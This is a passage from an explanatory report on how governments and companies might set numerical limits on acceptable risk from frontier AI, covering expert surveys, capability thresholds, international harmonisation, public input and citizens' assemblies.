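On average, the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed also agreed that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes limits hard to apply (1.23). They were neutral on average about whether a company should automatically be barred from releasing a system that exceeds a risk limit (0.00).

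The usual reply is to apply the limit indirectly. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to help set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that AI helps someone start a pandemic. Analysts might conclude that a model able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus would exceed that limit. Regulators could then have models tested for that ability, which is much easier to measure than the chance of a pandemic, though the analysts' conclusion would still be an uncertain judgment.

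Opponents of strict rules also point out that refusing AI has downsides. In the AI Policy Institute's summary, they argue that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and that premature rules would sacrifice those gains and help China. HSE makes a comparable point about electricity, which kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more lives.

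This objection works well against survey questions that mention no benefits, such as SARA's question about aviation, but less well against SARA's bargain, which half the sample refused despite the enormous benefits offered. A regulator could also limit the net risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which can make a new risk acceptable if it comes with equal or greater reductions in risk elsewhere. If AI added 0.3 percentage points to the chance of extinction but removed 0.5 points by preventing pandemics, it would meet this standard. However, both figures would be guesses, and developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the reduction.

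Finally, one country's limit doesn't bind another. A strict Australian rule wouldn't stop a laboratory in California or Beijing, so Australians might lose some of AI's benefits without becoming much safer. HSE accepts that what is unacceptable in one society may be tolerable in another. That is harmless when the danger is a chemical plant, but a society that tolerates a risk of extinction exposes all the others to it.

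A country with a large market can respond by refusing products from companies that exceed its limit. Smaller countries would need an international agreement. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues wanted countries to harmonise their thresholds (1.14), and HSE's own upper limits reflect international agreements. The hard part would be choosing whose answer to use. Adopting the strictest country's limit would give that country a veto, while using an average would override the people who refuse. Without comparable surveys in many countries, negotiators wouldn't know how much their publics disagree.

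### What proposals for AI say about the public

Most published proposals want the public to have some say but stop short of letting it choose the number. The experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues favoured panels that bring together governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They also rated who should provide input:

| Source of input | Average score (−2 to 2) |
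|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The public came last, well behind the AI companies. The questions covered AI risks in general, for which it makes sense to distinguish the people most affected from everyone else. That distinction doesn't apply to extinction, which would affect everyone.

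Some participants doubted that the public knows enough about the technology to contribute much. A lack of technical knowledge is a good reason not to rely on the public's estimate of the risk, but a weaker reason to ignore the limit the public would set on it. Passengers can say how safe they want flying to be without understanding jet engines.

The experts gave similar support to basing risk limits on expert opinion (0.63), on limits in other industries (0.61) and on cost–benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about Starr's approach of inferring limits from everyday behaviour such as driving (−0.02). Because that approach relies on what people do, the score doesn't measure what the experts think of survey answers.

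Alongside the survey, the researchers held an online consultation that anyone could join. Only 45 people took part; 12 stressed expert assessment and 8 stressed public consultation. Open invitations like this mostly reach people who already follow the subject.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* (Choi and Rogers, 2025) reports on a discussion among AI developers, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Participants acknowledged that any threshold contains value judgments, which a precise-looking probability can hide, and they wanted continuous engagement with the public. Some doubted that aviation's limits could be copied for AI, because AI is new, keeps changing and has many uses. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

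Some governments already give their officials similar advice about other dangers. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends that decision makers take explicit steps to involve the public alongside the technical analysis, and find out what people are concerned about and why. A survey that records only a percentage leaves out those concerns and the reasons for them.

### Whether anyone has adopted a public limit

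No such limit has turned up in the main AI laws or in published accounts of companies' safety policies. *Bounding the Black Box*, from April 2026, finds that no major regulatory framework puts a number on acceptable risk or provides a technical method for checking whether a system meets one. The European Union's AI Act has a numerical threshold, but it applies to the amount of computation used to train a model, which is at best a rough guide to the model's danger. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate".

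Companies mostly use capability thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, a phrase that describes a real danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. Two companies could test equally capable models and disagree about whether the help was meaningful.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors", according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. A company could meet that commitment by consulting a few specialists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, gave one company 0 per cent for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. That score may not be typical of the industry, but it shows that a company can publish a safety policy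 without asking anyone outside how much danger is acceptable.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly could avoid some of the weaknesses of a poll. Organisers select perhaps 100 people at random, with quotas so that the group resembles the country. Members spend several days hearing from and questioning experts, then discuss the issue and make recommendations. Unlike SARA's respondents, they would have time to learn how 1 in 1,000 differs from 1 in a million, to ask what "catastrophe" means, and to consider waiting as well as accepting or refusing.

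The closest AI example so far is an online exercise by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (CIP, 2023) reports how about 1,000 Americans ranked statements about making AI safe. Participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. They also worried about misuse and relying too heavily on technology that people don't understand. The report includes a response from OpenAI and recommends creating forums for public input and giving them real power.

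This was much closer to a survey than to an assembly, and none of its main findings is a numerical limit. The results fit the most plausible reading of SARA's aviation question, which is that people who ask for airline-grade safety mainly want strict oversight. An assembly might likewise prefer to recommend inspections and licences without naming a probability.

Assemblies have their own weaknesses. With 100 members, the margin of error on an even vote is about 10 percentage points, so a narrow result is weak evidence of what the country thinks. Results also depend on who speaks. Some people raised their estimates of the risk after the Harvard talk, and a more sceptical speaker might have had the opposite effect. Members who spend days on the subject also stop being typical of the public, which hasn't heard the same evidence.

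HSE's procedure for toxic chemicals at work could be a model for including an assembly in regulation. One committee assessed the scientific evidence on each substance. For substances with no identifiable safe level, a second committee weighed the danger to health against the cost of reducing it, and the public could comment before the limit took effect. For AI, forecasters could estimate the risk and an assembly could consider how much risk to allow, ideally before seeing the forecasts. A government could also run two assemblies with different speakers. If both reached similar limits, the choice of speakers probably would not explain the result.
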